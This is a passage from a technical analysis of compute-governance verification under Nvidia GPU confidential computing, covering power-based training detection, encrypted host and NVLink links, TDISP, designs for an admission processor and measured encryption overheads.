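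Nobody seems to have repeated these experiments with confidential mode switched on. The compute engines work on decrypted data at full speed, so training should still produce its characteristic power pattern. But encryption slows transfers, which could shift the timing enough that a classifier trained on runs without confidential mode would misclassify workloads.

There is evidence that these classifiers don't transfer well. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested Gargiulo and Kulp's published classifiers on new recordings from an H200. The version trained without disguises missed every part of a run in which training and inference shared the GPU. The version trained with disguises caught that run but also labelled all prompt processing, a normal part of inference, as training.

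### Checking power against a declaration

Kimpson's own method needs no examples of training. The operator declares what the chip will run, the inspector records the chip's current during that work, and an alarm later goes off if the current no longer resembles the recording. In the test, the declared work was idling and running a small language model with 168 million weights. The monitor detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among the inference, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. The chip was idle for all but about half an hour of that time, so the false-alarm rate is less impressive than it sounds.

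An alarm shows only that the chip ran an undeclared workload. Both scientific computing and training trigger it if undeclared, so an inspector would have to investigate before accusing anyone.

The monitor's weak point is the original recording used to set its alarm threshold. Kimpson found that an operator could keep the monitor from detecting the best-hidden run by including about 90 seconds of training in the 28 minutes of recordings. The monitor then raised no alarms during declared work and appeared to function normally. To prevent this, the inspector would have to make sure that no training happens during the recording, which is difficult in confidential mode because the inspector can't see what is running.

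A meter on a whole building is easier to install than a probe on every chip. In large training runs, the chips compute together and then pause to exchange results about once a second, so the building's power draw rises and falls at the same rate. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tested a detector for this rhythm on simulated data. The detector caught at least 96% of undisguised runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1%, when the meter took at least two readings a second.

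Varying the amount of work in each training step very widely was the only one of the eight disguises tested that often defeated the detector. The best version still hid 13% of runs after a full day, but in a small-scale test it needed 93% more computation to reach the same result. A large battery between the chips and the meter could flatten the rhythm in power draw without slowing training. The inspector would then have to put a meter on the battery or on the chips' side of it. The simulation also relies on an untested model of how inference draws power, so I put less weight on these figures than on the single-chip measurements.

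### How much computation power readings can rule out

Detecting training is easier than measuring how much of it took place. An inspector can't simply convert a power meter's readings into a count of operations, because the energy per operation varies widely. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) measured between 0.79 and 19.5 picojoules per operation on an A100, an older Nvidia chip. The figure depended mostly on the number format and partly on the numbers themselves.

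An operator can exploit this by running its declared work as cheaply as possible and spending the energy it saves on hidden work. The most it could hide, as a share of what the chip can do in the declared format, is

β = min[ h(r₁ − r₀)/r₂ + b, (1 − h)γ ]

The first term is the limit set by energy. Here h is the share of the chip's capacity that the declared work uses, r₁ and r₀ are the highest and lowest plausible energy per declared operation, and r₂ is the energy per hidden operation. The extra amount b comes from uncertainty about the chip's idle power. The second term is the limit set by time, where γ is how much faster the hidden work's number format runs.

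Suppose the declared work uses 42% of the chip's capacity in 16-bit arithmetic, and the hidden work uses 8-bit arithmetic, which runs twice as fast. The measured energies are 2.19, 1.10 and 0.51 picojoules, and b is about 0.26. The energy limit is 0.42 × (2.19 − 1.10)/0.51 + 0.26, or about 1.16. The time limit is 0.58 × 2, also 1.16. So an inspector reading the meter can't rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the chip's full 16-bit capacity.

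That is a worst case, and the extremes may not all be reachable at once. The researchers constructed a schedule that hid at least 41%. The worst case falls to 5.9% under the most favourable assumptions, which include letting the inspector rerun the declared work and observe the chip's operating conditions. But rerunning the work requires the customer's code and data, which confidential mode withholds from the inspector.

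### Counting chips and bytes

A cruder calculation, using only the number of chips and how long they ran, puts a firmer limit on the size of a training run. An A100 can do at most 624 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so 1,000 of them would need about five years at full speed to reach 10²⁶ operations, the reporting threshold in a US executive order that was in force until January 2025. An inspector can therefore rule out a very large training run without learning anything else about the work.

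The inspector also has to know which chips are working together. In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) suggest having the chips identify one another over encrypted connections. The same mechanism could limit how many chips can connect. It adds encryption but doesn't require anyone to read what the chips exchange.

There is less evidence on traffic volume than on power. AES-GCM ciphertext is as long as the original message plus a tag, so an inspector on the host link can work out the size of a message by counting bytes. A model with 30 billion weights of two bytes each should arrive as about 60 gigabytes of ciphertext, unless the customer pads it to disguise its size.

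Rahman and Tajdari credit some of their classifier's success with multi-GPU training to the way GPUs exchange data over NVLink. But their nine sensors measure PCIe traffic, not NVLink traffic, so the classifier can only have picked up the exchanges indirectly. An admission processor on the host link would miss them too. Byte counts are probably more useful on the network between servers, where heavy, regular exchanges would suggest that the servers are working on one job.

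### Why a gate can't refuse one encrypted command

An admission processor on the host link can stop traffic, but the encryption should prevent it from removing one message and letting the rest through. I infer this from the published design and know of no test of it on an H100.

The tag on each message depends on the channel's message count. If the gate drops message 58, the driver still moves on to message 59, which the GPU checks against a count of 58 and rejects. The same should happen to every later message on that channel. Altered and replayed messages fail the same check.

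In practice, the gate can only pass or cut a whole session. Each channel has its own count, so the gate could in principle break one and leave the others working, but it couldn't tell which channel carried the forbidden kernel, and a job that lost a channel would probably stall anyway. Starting a new session means resetting the GPU, which wipes its memory, so a customer cut off in the middle of a training run would lose all progress since the last saved copy.

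The plaintext queue pointers are a possible exception. Gu and colleagues think a host might be able to skip or repeat management calls by changing these pointers. That would let a gate interfere with how the driver manages the chip. But the contents of the calls would still be encrypted, so the gate would have little basis for choosing which to skip. This method would also depend on a flaw that Nvidia may fix.

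The gate can also delay messages. The tags don't depend on arrival time, so the GPU should accept a late message unless another part of the software times out. A rule-setter could slow a customer down this way as a milder penalty than cutting the session, but the delay would affect both permitted and forbidden work.

An inspector can't use power measurements to decide whether to admit a job, because the job draws power only after it starts. A delay of a few seconds hardly matters for a training run that lasts weeks, but it is a serious problem for a rule meant to stop a single short job.

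False alarms are another reason not to connect a classifier directly to the gate. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier wrongly flagged about 3% of non-training work. If that rate applied to every 30-second window, a chip that did nothing but inference would set off about 88 false alarms a day. The errors would probably cluster on particular workloads, so the customers who run those workloads would get most of the false alarms.

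### Rules that need no plaintext

The rules that hold up best control whether somebody may use the accelerator at all. O'Gara and colleagues describe a scheme in which a chip works only while it holds a valid licence. Petrie and Aarne suggest that modified firmware might be enough for a simple version, in which the manufacturer or a regulator periodically renews the authorization. Neither scheme requires inspecting the workload to switch the chip off.

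| Rule | What the inspector needs | Can it work under encryption? |
|---|---|---|
| The chip runs only with a licence | Control of the chip's firmware or power | Yes |
| Use stays below a number of hours | A trusted clock and a sign of activity | Yes |
| No more than a set number of chips work together | A count of chips and control of their connections | Yes |
| Total computation stays below a cap | Number of chips, hours and top speed | Only as an upper limit |
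| Chips declared for inference do no training | A trusted power probe and examples of known work | Often, with some errors |
| Only approved kernels run | The code or a trustworthy hash of it | No |
| A banned model does not run | The weights or the outputs | No |
| Training excludes certain data | The data or a trustworthy record of it | No |

An inspector can't get around the last three by keeping a list of forbidden ciphertexts. The count changes with every message, so the driver encrypts the same kernel to a different ciphertext each time.

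Physical measurements might reveal more about a model than the table suggests. Gargiulo and Kulp cite attacks that recovered the design of a neural network, and even its weights, from a chip's physical emissions. An inspector who relied on such an attack would take the secrets that the customer used confidential mode to protect.

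## Do newer accelerators leave room for a processor on the link?

Many newer servers still have a host link where somebody could insert a processor, but it would receive ciphertext, as it would in front of an H100. In Nvidia's newest racks, the CPU and GPU don't communicate over an ordinary PCIe link, and the protected area covers 72 GPUs and the connections between them.

### Moving the encryption into the link

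The H100's driver encrypts data in software through a staging buffer, which takes CPU time and an extra copy of the data. Nertney and Mandakolathur describe a faster alternative for later chips, in which the GPU reads the confidential virtual machine's private memory directly and the hardware at both ends of the link encrypts the traffic. This method relies on two additions to the PCIe standard.

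Integrity and data encryption (IDE) protects PCIe traffic, which travels in small packets. Each packet has a header that gives an address, a length and whether the packet is a read or a write, and many also have a payload. IDE encrypts the payload with AES-GCM, the cipher the H100 uses, and adds a tag that covers both payload and header. Software doesn't have to encrypt anything once the keys are in place.

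IDE doesn't determine which devices may touch a virtual machine's private memory. That is the job of the TEE Device Interface Security Protocol (TDISP). A TEE, or trusted execution environment, is any sealed environment of this kind, including a confidential virtual machine. In outline, TDISP works like this:

1. Trusted firmware on the CPU checks the device's certificates over an SPDM session and installs IDE keys at both ends.
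2. The hypervisor assigns the device to a virtual machine, and the firmware has the device lock its settings so that the hypervisor can't alter them afterwards.
3. Software in the virtual machine examines the device's attestation and decides whether to accept it.
4. If it accepts, the CPU lets the device read and write the virtual machine's private memory.
5. If a locked setting changes or the encryption fails, the device enters an error state and loses its access.

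TEE-I/O is the combination of IDE and TDISP. Both the CPU and the GPU have to support it. Intel's version is called TDX Connect, and AMD's is called SEV-TIO.

The change also moves the keys. On an H100, the driver in the customer's virtual machine holds them. With IDE, the CPU's firmware puts them straight into the link hardware, so the customer's software has no copy to give an inspector.

### Encrypting each hop or the whole route

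Many servers have PCIe switches between the CPU and the GPUs, and IDE can protect traffic through a switch in two ways. Link IDE protects one hop at a time. The switch decrypts each packet when it arrives and encrypts it again for the next hop, so it has the plaintext. Selective IDE protects the whole route between the CPU and the GPU, and the switch forwards packets that it can't decrypt. The headers stay unencrypted because the switch needs the addresses to route the packets.

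With link IDE, a switch between the CPU and GPU could read all the commands and data the GPU fetches. With selective IDE, the switch could work out only where the data came from, how much there was and when it moved. Nertney and Mandakolathur specify that such a switch should support "IDE flow through" for TDISP to work, which matches selective IDE.

An admission processor on the host link would be in much the same position as a switch:

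| Protection on the host link | What the gate can read | Can it stop one job and let the others through? |
|---|---|---|
| None | Everything | Yes |
| Staging buffer, as on the H100 | Addresses, sizes and timing | Almost certainly not |
| Link IDE, with the gate as one of the hops | Everything | Yes, because it encrypts the next hop itself |
| Selective IDE | Headers and timing | No |

Blocking a message disrupts more under Selective IDE than on the H100, where a gate that dropped a message would probably break one channel. IDE numbers the packets on a stream, so a missing packet makes the next check fail and the whole stream becomes unusable. Under TDISP, the virtual machine then loses the GPU.

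Direct access to private memory should also close some of the leaks that Gu and colleagues found on the H100. The driver could move its queues out of shared memory, so the host's software could no longer read the pointers. A physical device on the link could still read packet headers. It might count new submissions by detecting writes to the doorbell's address, although a newer option in the PCIe standard encrypts part of the header.

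A count of launches would not be very informative. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* explains that encryption adds a delay to every launch, which affects small pieces of work most. The company therefore recommends putting more work into each launch, and programmers have changed SGLang, a popular program for running language models, to replay recorded batches of kernels. A gate would then count fewer launches, and each could contain almost any kind of work.

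### Would TDISP accept a gate?

Whether there is room depends on what kind of device the gate presents itself as. If it only forwards packets, TDISP should treat it like a switch, and the virtual machine can use the GPU normally, but the gate can't read anything.

A gate that decrypts and re-encrypts is harder to place on the link. When the CPU's firmware locks a device, it specifies a selective stream that runs all the way to that device, so protecting each hop separately isn't enough. If the gate tried to impersonate the GPU to the CPU, so that it could end one stream and start another, it would fail the certificate check in step 1 because it doesn't have the GPU's private key.

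The gate could instead present its own certificate and act as the device, with the GPU hidden behind it. The outline of TDISP doesn't rule this out, since software in the virtual machine decides which devices to accept. The encryption would then end at the gate, as it does in the flexHEG design. But the gate would have to operate the GPU, and the customer would have to rely on the gate's attestation that the GPU was genuine. The GPU would either run unprotected inside a sealed enclosure or treat the gate as its CPU. Nvidia documents neither arrangement, and there is no published test of either, so this is an inference from how the protocol works.

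Nvidia's stated goals conflict with putting a processor on the link. Nertney and Mandakolathur list protection against interposers, devices inserted into a connection such as PCIe, as a main purpose of confidential mode. An admission processor on the host link is physically an interposer, so confidential mode is meant to defeat it even if a regulator installs it.

### What Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin protect

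Accounts of Blackwell disagree mainly because Nvidia described its features well before releasing all of them. The company advertised Blackwell as the first GPU with TEE-I/O. But confidential mode for the B200, a Blackwell data-centre chip, still used a staging buffer at general release, according to the August 2025 driver release notes (NVIDIA, 2025). In a white paper from the same month, Nertney and Mandakolathur wrote that systems could use inline encryption "in the future".

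Nvidia's later lists of supported systems give the number of GPUs but not the method of encrypting the host link, so the staging buffer is probably still the usual method on Blackwell. The method a server uses makes little difference to a gate, because both deliver ciphertext.

The links between GPUs have changed more. Hopper's eight-GPU mode leaves NVLink traffic in plaintext. According to a reply in the forum thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, Blackwell has encryption hardware in NVLink that works at close to full speed. That feature also arrived late. A user in the thread found that NVLink didn't appear in a confidential virtual machine with eight GPUs, and later confirmed that eight B200s worked with full encryption on Nvidia's 590 driver.

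Memory protection has changed least. The H100 doesn't encrypt its memory, and Nvidia's notes for the B200 don't mention memory encryption either. They do mention it for the RTX PRO 6000, a Blackwell card with its memory outside the GPU package, where somebody could tap the wires. Nvidia seems to encrypt only data that leaves the package.

Rubin is the generation after Blackwell. Its largest system, the Vera Rubin NVL72, is a rack with 72 Rubin GPUs and 36 of Nvidia's Vera CPUs. Nvidia's *Confidential AI Solutions* describes the rack as a single security domain that includes all the GPUs, CPUs and interconnects. VentureBeat reported that the rack "encrypts every bus". Neither description makes clear whether the memory inside a Rubin package is encrypted or only protected by a firewall.

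| System | Host link | Links between GPUs | Confidential mode in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 and H200 | Staging buffer | Plaintext | General release for one GPU or all eight |
| B200 and B300 | Staging buffer, with TEE-I/O in the design | Encrypted | Supported for one GPU or all eight |
| RTX PRO 6000 | Staging buffer | Not applicable | Supported for one GPU |
| Grace Blackwell NVL72 | Details not published | Details not published | Support announced in October 2026 |
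| Rubin NVL8 with Intel or AMD CPUs | Details not published | Details not published | Support announced in October 2026 |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | Encrypted | Encrypted | Announced in January 2026, no release date given |

The entries for Hopper, the B200 and the B300 come mostly from NVIDIA's *Release Notes* for Confidential Containers, a reference design for running confidential workloads. Version 1.0.0, the first general release, included the B200, and version 1.1.0 added the B300. Both versions require the operator to put every GPU in the server into confidential mode. A customer who wants several GPUs to work together must take all of them in a single confidential virtual machine. An operator therefore can't leave one GPU in the group unprotected for an inspector to watch.

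There is less evidence about the racks. *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026), from the Chinese news site Sina, reports that on 21 October 2026 Nvidia extended confidential computing to the Grace Blackwell NVL72 and to eight-GPU Rubin servers with x86 (Intel or AMD) CPUs. It adds that Google would support confidential computing on cloud machines built from GB300 NVL72 racks, but it doesn't list the Vera Rubin NVL72 among the newly supported systems. That rack went on general sale through Oracle's cloud six days later, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 Goes Live on Oracle Cloud at Gigawatt Scale* (2026), but this doesn't show that customers can turn on its confidential mode.

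Speed is becoming a weaker reason for customers to leave encryption off. Nvidia ran Qwen3.5, a model with 397 billion weights, on B300s with confidential mode off and then on. Throughput fell by 1.0% to 7.5%, depending on prompt length and the number of simultaneous requests. The company's headline figure of 98% of normal performance is near the better end of that range, and the test covered only inference. Even so, rule-setters shouldn't count on customers leaving encryption off for speed.

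### Other makers

IDE and TDISP belong to the PCIe standard, so any maker can use them. AMD's SEV-TIO lets a confidential virtual machine on an AMD CPU accept a suitable device from any company. It is less clear how closely AMD's own Instinct accelerators match what Nvidia offers.

The strictest published design came from Graphcore, a British chip company, and Microsoft, which built experimental encryption engines into Graphcore's GC200 accelerator. The customer encrypts code and data before sending them to the server, and only the accelerator decrypts them, so a processor on the link could not have read them, as with an H100. The design kept the host's CPU entirely outside the trust boundary without a confidential virtual machine. The researchers measured an overhead of less than 5% on a development board.

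Google and Amazon design accelerators for their own data centres, so they can set the security boundary differently. Google's Private AI Compute runs Gemini models on the company's TPUs inside sealed machines, and Google says even its own staff can't see users' data. Amazon's servers use its own Nitro cards to handle customers' storage and network traffic. In 2024, Amazon announced plans for an encrypted path from customers to its Trainium2 accelerators and to Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs. The Nitro card is the closest thing in commercial use to a third party's processor beside a customer's workload. Customers accept it because they trust Amazon's claim that its staff can't use it to read their data.

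Encryption that ends on the accelerator is therefore not peculiar to Nvidia, although Nvidia's version has the most public documentation.

### When the protected area is a whole rack

With a single H100, the place for a gate is clear, because everything from the CPU has to cross one PCIe link. In a Vera Rubin rack, the CPUs and GPUs communicate over NVLink-C2C, a direct connection between chips. CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72 server* gives its speed as 1.8 terabytes per second, about 14 times that of the H100's PCIe link. NVLink-C2C also lets the CPU and GPU share memory, so data can reach the GPU in many small reads as well as in large transfers that a gate could recognise. Retrofitting a gate would mean redesigning the board. The eight-GPU Rubin servers with x86 CPUs are a more plausible place for one, although it would still need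 the encryption keys.

The flexHEG method of counting computation also has a problem in a Rubin rack, because most of the results that carry its receipts would travel over encrypted NVLink. The inspector would have to either put 72 guarantee processors on the NVLink connections, each able to decrypt the traffic and keep up with it, or persuade Nvidia to build the counting into the GPUs.

A gate at the edge of the rack would be much easier to install, but it would receive only traffic to storage and to other racks. It also couldn't read GPU memory through the network card. An NVIDIA operations guide (2025) lists GPUDirect RDMA, which lets a network card read GPU memory directly, as unsupported in confidential mode on existing systems. Data for the network first goes to the customer's virtual machine, where the customer's software can encrypt it again.

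A job that fits inside one rack might be barely visible at the edge. Nvidia rates each Rubin GPU at about 35 quadrillion low-precision operations per second for training, or 2.5 × 10¹⁸ for the rack. At full speed, one rack would take about 15 months to reach 10²⁶ operations, the old US reporting threshold. The largest training runs need many racks, so the edge is still a useful place to look for them, but it is poorly suited to enforcing rules about smaller runs, fine-tuning, or which model a customer is using.

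The larger protected area does make some rules about the number of connected chips easier to enforce. On Hopper, the eight GPUs and their four NVLink switches are all assigned to the customer's virtual machine. On Blackwell, the program that configures the switches is installed on the host instead, according to *Deployment Guide for Confidential Computing* (Nertney, 2026). This is presumably safe because the data passing through the switches is encrypted. A host that controls the switches could limit how many GPUs work together without reading any of their traffic. In Hopper's eight-GPU mode, NVIDIA's attestation already covers the switches as well as the GPUs, so an outsider could check part of the arrangement.

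That control may not last. Nvidia's October announcement also introduced Confidential Bare Metal, in which the customer rents a dedicated server and manages all the software on it. Nvidia is aiming it at developers of frontier models who use other companies' data centres. The provider would no longer run a hypervisor, and might no longer configure the switches. It would still control the building, the power and the network outside the server.

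## What would it take to give an admission processor the keys?

An admission processor can read encrypted work only if the customer's software or the GPU's maker lets it. If it sat on the host link and impersonated the GPU, it would fail the certificate check because, according to Gu and colleagues, the GPU's signing key depends on a secret that only the chip's SEC2 engine can read.

This check seems to run in only one direction, since Gu and colleagues don't describe the GPU checking who the driver is. A gate could therefore probably open its own session with the GPU by acting as the driver. Getting the customer's side to accept the gate is harder, and there are three ways to do it.

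| Design | Who must change what | What the attestation must name |
|---|---|---|
| Two sessions joined at the gate | The gate's maker builds a device that can operate the GPU; the customer's software accepts the gate's certificate | The gate, its firmware and rules, and the GPU behind it |
| Copies of the session keys | The driver sends its keys and message counts to the gate | The modified driver and the gate that receives the keys |
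| A check in the GPU's firmware | Nvidia writes or signs new firmware | The new firmware and the rules it applies |

### Two sessions joined at the gate

Researchers built a version of the first design before any GPU had a confidential mode. *Enabling Privacy-Preserving, Compute- and Data-Intensive Computing using Heterogeneous Trusted Execution Environment* (2019) describes HETEE, in which a security controller shares a PCIe switch with the GPUs. The controller decrypts each task, verifies it and manages the queue. *Confidential Machine Learning within Graphcore IPUs* (2022) explains that a tamper-resistant chassis holds the controller and the accelerators, and that remote users open their encrypted channel to the chassis. Because the accelerators were ordinary commercial ones, secrecy depended on the chassis as well as the controller.

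In the HETEE design, the GPU's software runs on the controller. The prototype's controller, a board with a dual-core Arm processor, decrypted and verified each task and then sent it back to the host, where TensorFlow, the CUDA library and the GPU driver ran. The prototype therefore tested the decryption and the queue, but it left the plaintext on the host, which the design was meant to prevent.

A modern gate would have the same difficulty. To operate an Nvidia GPU, it has to run Nvidia's software, including the closed-source half of the driver, in a sealed environment, which makes it a small confidential server. Alternatively, CUDA could stay in the customer's virtual machine while the gate only decrypts and re-encrypts the driver's messages. That takes much less software, but the gate would have to inspect a stream of small kernels instead of a whole task.

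The main advantage of two sessions is that each has its own message counts. The gate can drop a forbidden command on the customer's side and number the next one correctly on the GPU's side, so a refusal no longer breaks the channel. The gate would also have to send the driver an error message, or the driver would keep waiting for the dropped command to finish.

The disadvantage is that the customer can no longer check the GPU directly. The gate could pass on the GPU's signed report, but this would prove only that the gate can reach a genuine H100, not that it sends the customer's work there. The customer has to trust the gate for that, so the gate needs its own attestation, and somebody has to publish the expected hashes of its firmware.

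### Copies of the session keys

The second design doesn't change the GPU. Gu and colleagues saw CUDA's half of the driver request its keys from the open-source half inside the operating system. A modified version of the open-source half could check a gate's attestation and then send it the same keys. Nobody seems to have built this, but it is probably the quickest of the three designs to try because Nvidia doesn't have to sign anything.

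The gate would also need each channel's message counts, and new keys whenever the driver replaces the old ones. According to NVIDIA's August 2025 release notes, drivers could not yet replace keys during a session on Blackwell GPUs or in Hopper's eight-GPU mode. In those cases, a customer would have to shut down the virtual machine and start it again to withdraw the gate's access.

A dishonest customer could send the keys for some channels and withhold the others. The gate can counter this by blocking any message it can't decrypt, since the tag shows whether the key is right. A customer who encrypts twice is harder to stop. The customer's application could encrypt the weights itself, send them as ordinary data, and decrypt them on the GPU with a kernel written for the purpose. The gate would remove the outer layer of encryption and be left with ciphertext, so it would have to recognise the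 decryption kernel and refuse it. Double encryption also works against a gate that joins two sessions.

AES-GCM uses the same key to encrypt and decrypt, so a gate that holds the key can both read messages and write ones that the GPU will accept. A faulty or compromised gate could therefore alter the customer's computation without detection.

With copies of the keys, the gate could in principle refuse a single command by replacing it with a harmless one. But the replacement would have to reuse the original's key and count, which GCM forbids. Petrie and Aarne warn that even one repeat can expose secret keys. The replacement is safe only if nobody can tap the wires between the gate and the GPU. Key copies therefore suit an inspector that reads and reports, or one that cuts off the whole session.

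The attestation could mislead people under this design. The GPU's report covers its own firmware and settings, so it would probably look the same. The modified driver would appear only in the virtual machine's report, and only if that report included a measurement of the driver. Someone who sends prompts to the customer's model would have to check both reports and know that this version of the driver shares its keys.

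The design may also be short-lived. Once link encryption replaces the staging buffer, the driver will have no keys to copy, and Intel or AMD would have to take part.

### A check in the GPU's firmware

The third design moves the check to where the work is already in plaintext, so no new device receives a key. Petrie and Aarne note that Nvidia reportedly puts 10 to 40 small programmable processors on each GPU. One group runs GSP, the chip's resource manager, which reportedly has access to everything in the GPU, including the memory controllers.

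Only Nvidia can make this change, because the GPU won't run firmware without Nvidia's signature. A firmware update could still arrive much sooner than new hardware. Petrie and Aarne estimate that accelerators with built-in inspection hardware would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older ones in frontier AI development, from the day the manufacturer starts work. They also see two weaknesses in firmware. Outside auditors would find it hard to confirm what firmware on a proprietary chip is doing. And if the chip lacks the right protections, an attacker with physical access could make it accept a forged signature by disturbing the voltage just as the chip checks it.

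The check has to run on a processor that kernel launches pass through, and it isn't clear from public evidence which one that is. Asad and Grunseid write that every kernel submission passes through an encrypted channel to GSP. Gu and colleagues found that GSP communicates only with the half of the driver that runs in the operating system, and they suspect that CUDA submits its launches through SEC2. Gu and colleagues examined the driver more closely, whereas Asad and Grunseid worked mostly from timings and traces of calls on the CPU, but neither team could see inside the chip.

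These small processors also limit what the check can do. Petrie and Aarne would like a guarantee processor powerful enough to repeat the work of one of the 192 compute units on a Blackwell chip. A control processor is far less powerful. It could probably compare the hash of a kernel's code with a list, read the sizes in a launch record or add up operations, but it couldn't rerun the customer's work to check a declaration.

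Attestation would change least under this design, because the GPU's report already covers its firmware. But if the firmware loads the rules later from a separate file, the firmware's hash doesn't identify which rules are in force, so the report would need to record them separately.

### Can the gate read commands but not data?

A customer might accept a gate that can read commands but not weights or prompts. The H100's 44 session keys look promising for this because they already separate traffic by engine, direction and driver half. The reasoning below is based on the key table that Gu and colleagues published, and nobody has tested it.

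Gu and colleagues infer that code and user data are both encrypted with copy-engine keys, because both are large. Since all channels on a copy engine share its keys, a key that lets the gate read a kernel also decrypts any weights or prompts sent through the same engine.

| Keys the gate holds | What it could read | What would stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| All incoming copy-engine keys | Code, weights, training data and prompts on their way in | Generated text and newly trained weights on their way out |
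| SEC2's data key for CUDA | Arguments and launch records, if CUDA sends them this way | Code and bulk data |
| The incoming key of one reserved copy engine | Whatever the customer sends through that engine | Whatever the customer sends through the other seven |

The split by direction is real but not very helpful. It would protect a newly trained model as it leaves the GPU and hide a chatbot's answers, but it would expose the questions and the original weights.

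The SEC2 key comes closest to separating commands from data. With it, the gate could read how many threads each launch uses, the sizes of the matrices, and the addresses of the code and data. If it also had a record of which kernel was at each address, it could check a limit on computation with some confidence. But it couldn't read the code itself, so the customer could run anything under a launch record that looked like an ordinary matrix multiplication. This option also depends on a guess about how CUDA uses SEC2.

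Reserving one copy engine for code seems like a good solution. The driver would send every kernel through, say, engine 0 and give the gate only that engine's incoming key. Weights and prompts would travel through the other seven engines under keys the gate doesn't have.

However, the GPU doesn't distinguish code from data by how it arrived. A customer could bypass the gate by sending a forbidden kernel through engine 3 as if it were a block of weights, then launching it by its address. For the separation to work, the GPU would have to prevent code from running unless it came through the gate.

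A customer might still get around that rule. Copy engines may be able to move plaintext from one part of protected memory to another, so a customer could bring in a kernel as data and then copy it over an approved one. A running kernel can also write to memory, and could assemble a new program there. To prevent this, the GPU would have to mark the approved code as read-only and execute nothing else. Operating systems enforce a similar rule on ordinary processors. Here it would have to be in the GPU's firmware or hardware, where the customer's driver couldn't switch it off, so this too would require Nvidia's involvement.

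If Nvidia is willing to help, it could create separate keys for code instead of reserving an engine. A driver update added the two memory-wiping keys, which suggests that new keys don't require a new chip. The rule against running other code would still be necessary.

Separating code from data also limits what the gate can detect, however well the separation works. A permitted model and a banned one may use the same matrix-multiplication kernels and differ only in their weights. The gate could enforce a list of approved kernels using only the code, and could probably count operations if it also had the launch records. But it couldn't identify which model was running unless the models had different shapes.

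### Reading the GPU's memory directly

An admission processor would not need the session keys if it could read decrypted work from the GPU's memory, as Petrie and Aarne suggest for a plug-in guarantee processor. Confidential mode blocked such reads when they wrote in April 2025, but they thought Nvidia might have to change that anyway to make confidential computing efficient across several servers.

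The block was still in place that August. NVIDIA's release notes list GPUDirect RDMA, the feature for such reads, as incompatible with confidential mode, and it isn't on their separate list of features that a later release might enable. The notes also rule out sharing memory with external devices, on the grounds that a sealed environment can't allow it. According to NVIDIA's operations guide, memory handles (references that one program or device gives another to let it use a region of memory) can't leave the trust boundary either.

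The restriction probably still holds on Hopper and Blackwell servers. Gu and colleagues report that even with driver version 590, both generations support encrypted transfers only through staging buffers. Linux gained its first support for PCIe link encryption and device authentication in February 2026, with more planned, so the software that would let a virtual machine accept other devices is still incomplete.

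Nvidia has a commercial reason to relax the rule. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) reports that routing data through the CPU limits traffic between confidential H100 servers in the cloud to 3 gigabytes per second, compared with 40 without confidential mode. If Nvidia lets authenticated network cards read GPU memory to fix this, an authenticated guarantee processor might be able to use the same route. The customer would still have to agree to admit it.

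Direct memory access would let the device see the weights, prompts and intermediate results as well as the commands, unless the GPU restricted it to certain addresses. The device could read only what had already arrived in memory, so to stop a job before it starts, the GPU would have to hold each launch until the device had finished reading. Petrie and Aarne add that a sophisticated operator might be able to falsify the reads if they pass through several other components.

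### The arithmetic of encryption

A gate that holds keys has to decrypt everything it inspects. Petrie and Aarne estimated how much computation this kind of encryption takes. AES with a 256-bit key applies 14 rounds of about four operations to each byte, which they round to 50 operations. GCM's tag adds about half as much again, for a total of roughly 75. An H100 can do 1.98 × 10¹⁵ operations per second on 8-bit integers, so the cost as a share of the chip's capacity is

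share = bytes per second × 75 / (1.98 × 10¹⁵)

This gives 3% for NVLink traffic at 900 gigabytes per second and 11% for traffic between the chip and its memory at 3 terabytes per second. The published figure for PCIe is 0.5%, which matches the PCIe bandwidth of 128 gigabytes per second. The formula printed beside it mistakenly repeats the memory bandwidth, which would give 11%.

These figures are for encrypting each byte once. A gate that joins two sessions has to decrypt each byte and encrypt it again, which doubles them to about 1% for PCIe and 7% for NVLink, not counting the inspection itself. However, dedicated encryption circuits are much more efficient than general-purpose arithmetic, and network cards with built-in encryption already handle up to 100 gigabytes per second.

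PCIe traffic is currently far below the link's limit. Asad and Grunseid measured about 10 gigabytes per second to a B200 in confidential mode, because the driver uses only one CPU core at a time to encrypt data for each GPU. At that rate, the formula gives 0.04% of an H100, and a gate could keep up using one or two ordinary processor cores. This will change once the link hardware takes over the encryption and removes the bottleneck.

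### Measured slowdowns

Measurements suggest that the slowdown from confidential mode depends less on the amount of arithmetic than on the number of separate messages. *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (Zhu, Yin and colleagues, 2024) reported some of the earliest measurements, using models with 8 to 70 billion weights. Chrapek and colleagues later ran a smaller model on a rented H100. *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) covered a harder case, in which one H100 repeatedly switched between three models. In 2026, Asad and Grunseid tested B200s on a single server, changing only the confidential settings.

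| Measurement | Chip | Work | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | H100 and H200 | Inference on one GPU | 0–9% |
| Chrapek and colleagues | H100 | Inference on one GPU | 4–8% |
| Martínez Ibarra and colleagues | H100 | Inference with frequent model swaps | 31–41% |
| Asad and Grunseid | B200 | Inference with tuned software | 1–3% |
| Asad and Grunseid | B200 | Inference with stock software | 30–40% |
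| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s | Training | 10–13% |

The loss from swapping models is large because every swap sends a whole model, 16 to 27 gigabytes, through the encrypted link. Martínez Ibarra and colleagues reported this loss as 45–70% higher throughput with confidential mode off. Usually, though, one model stays on the GPU, and the loss shrinks as the GPU gets more work per request. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) found a fairly stable gap in throughput, although the larger of its two models reached its limit with fewer simultaneous requests when confidential mode was on.

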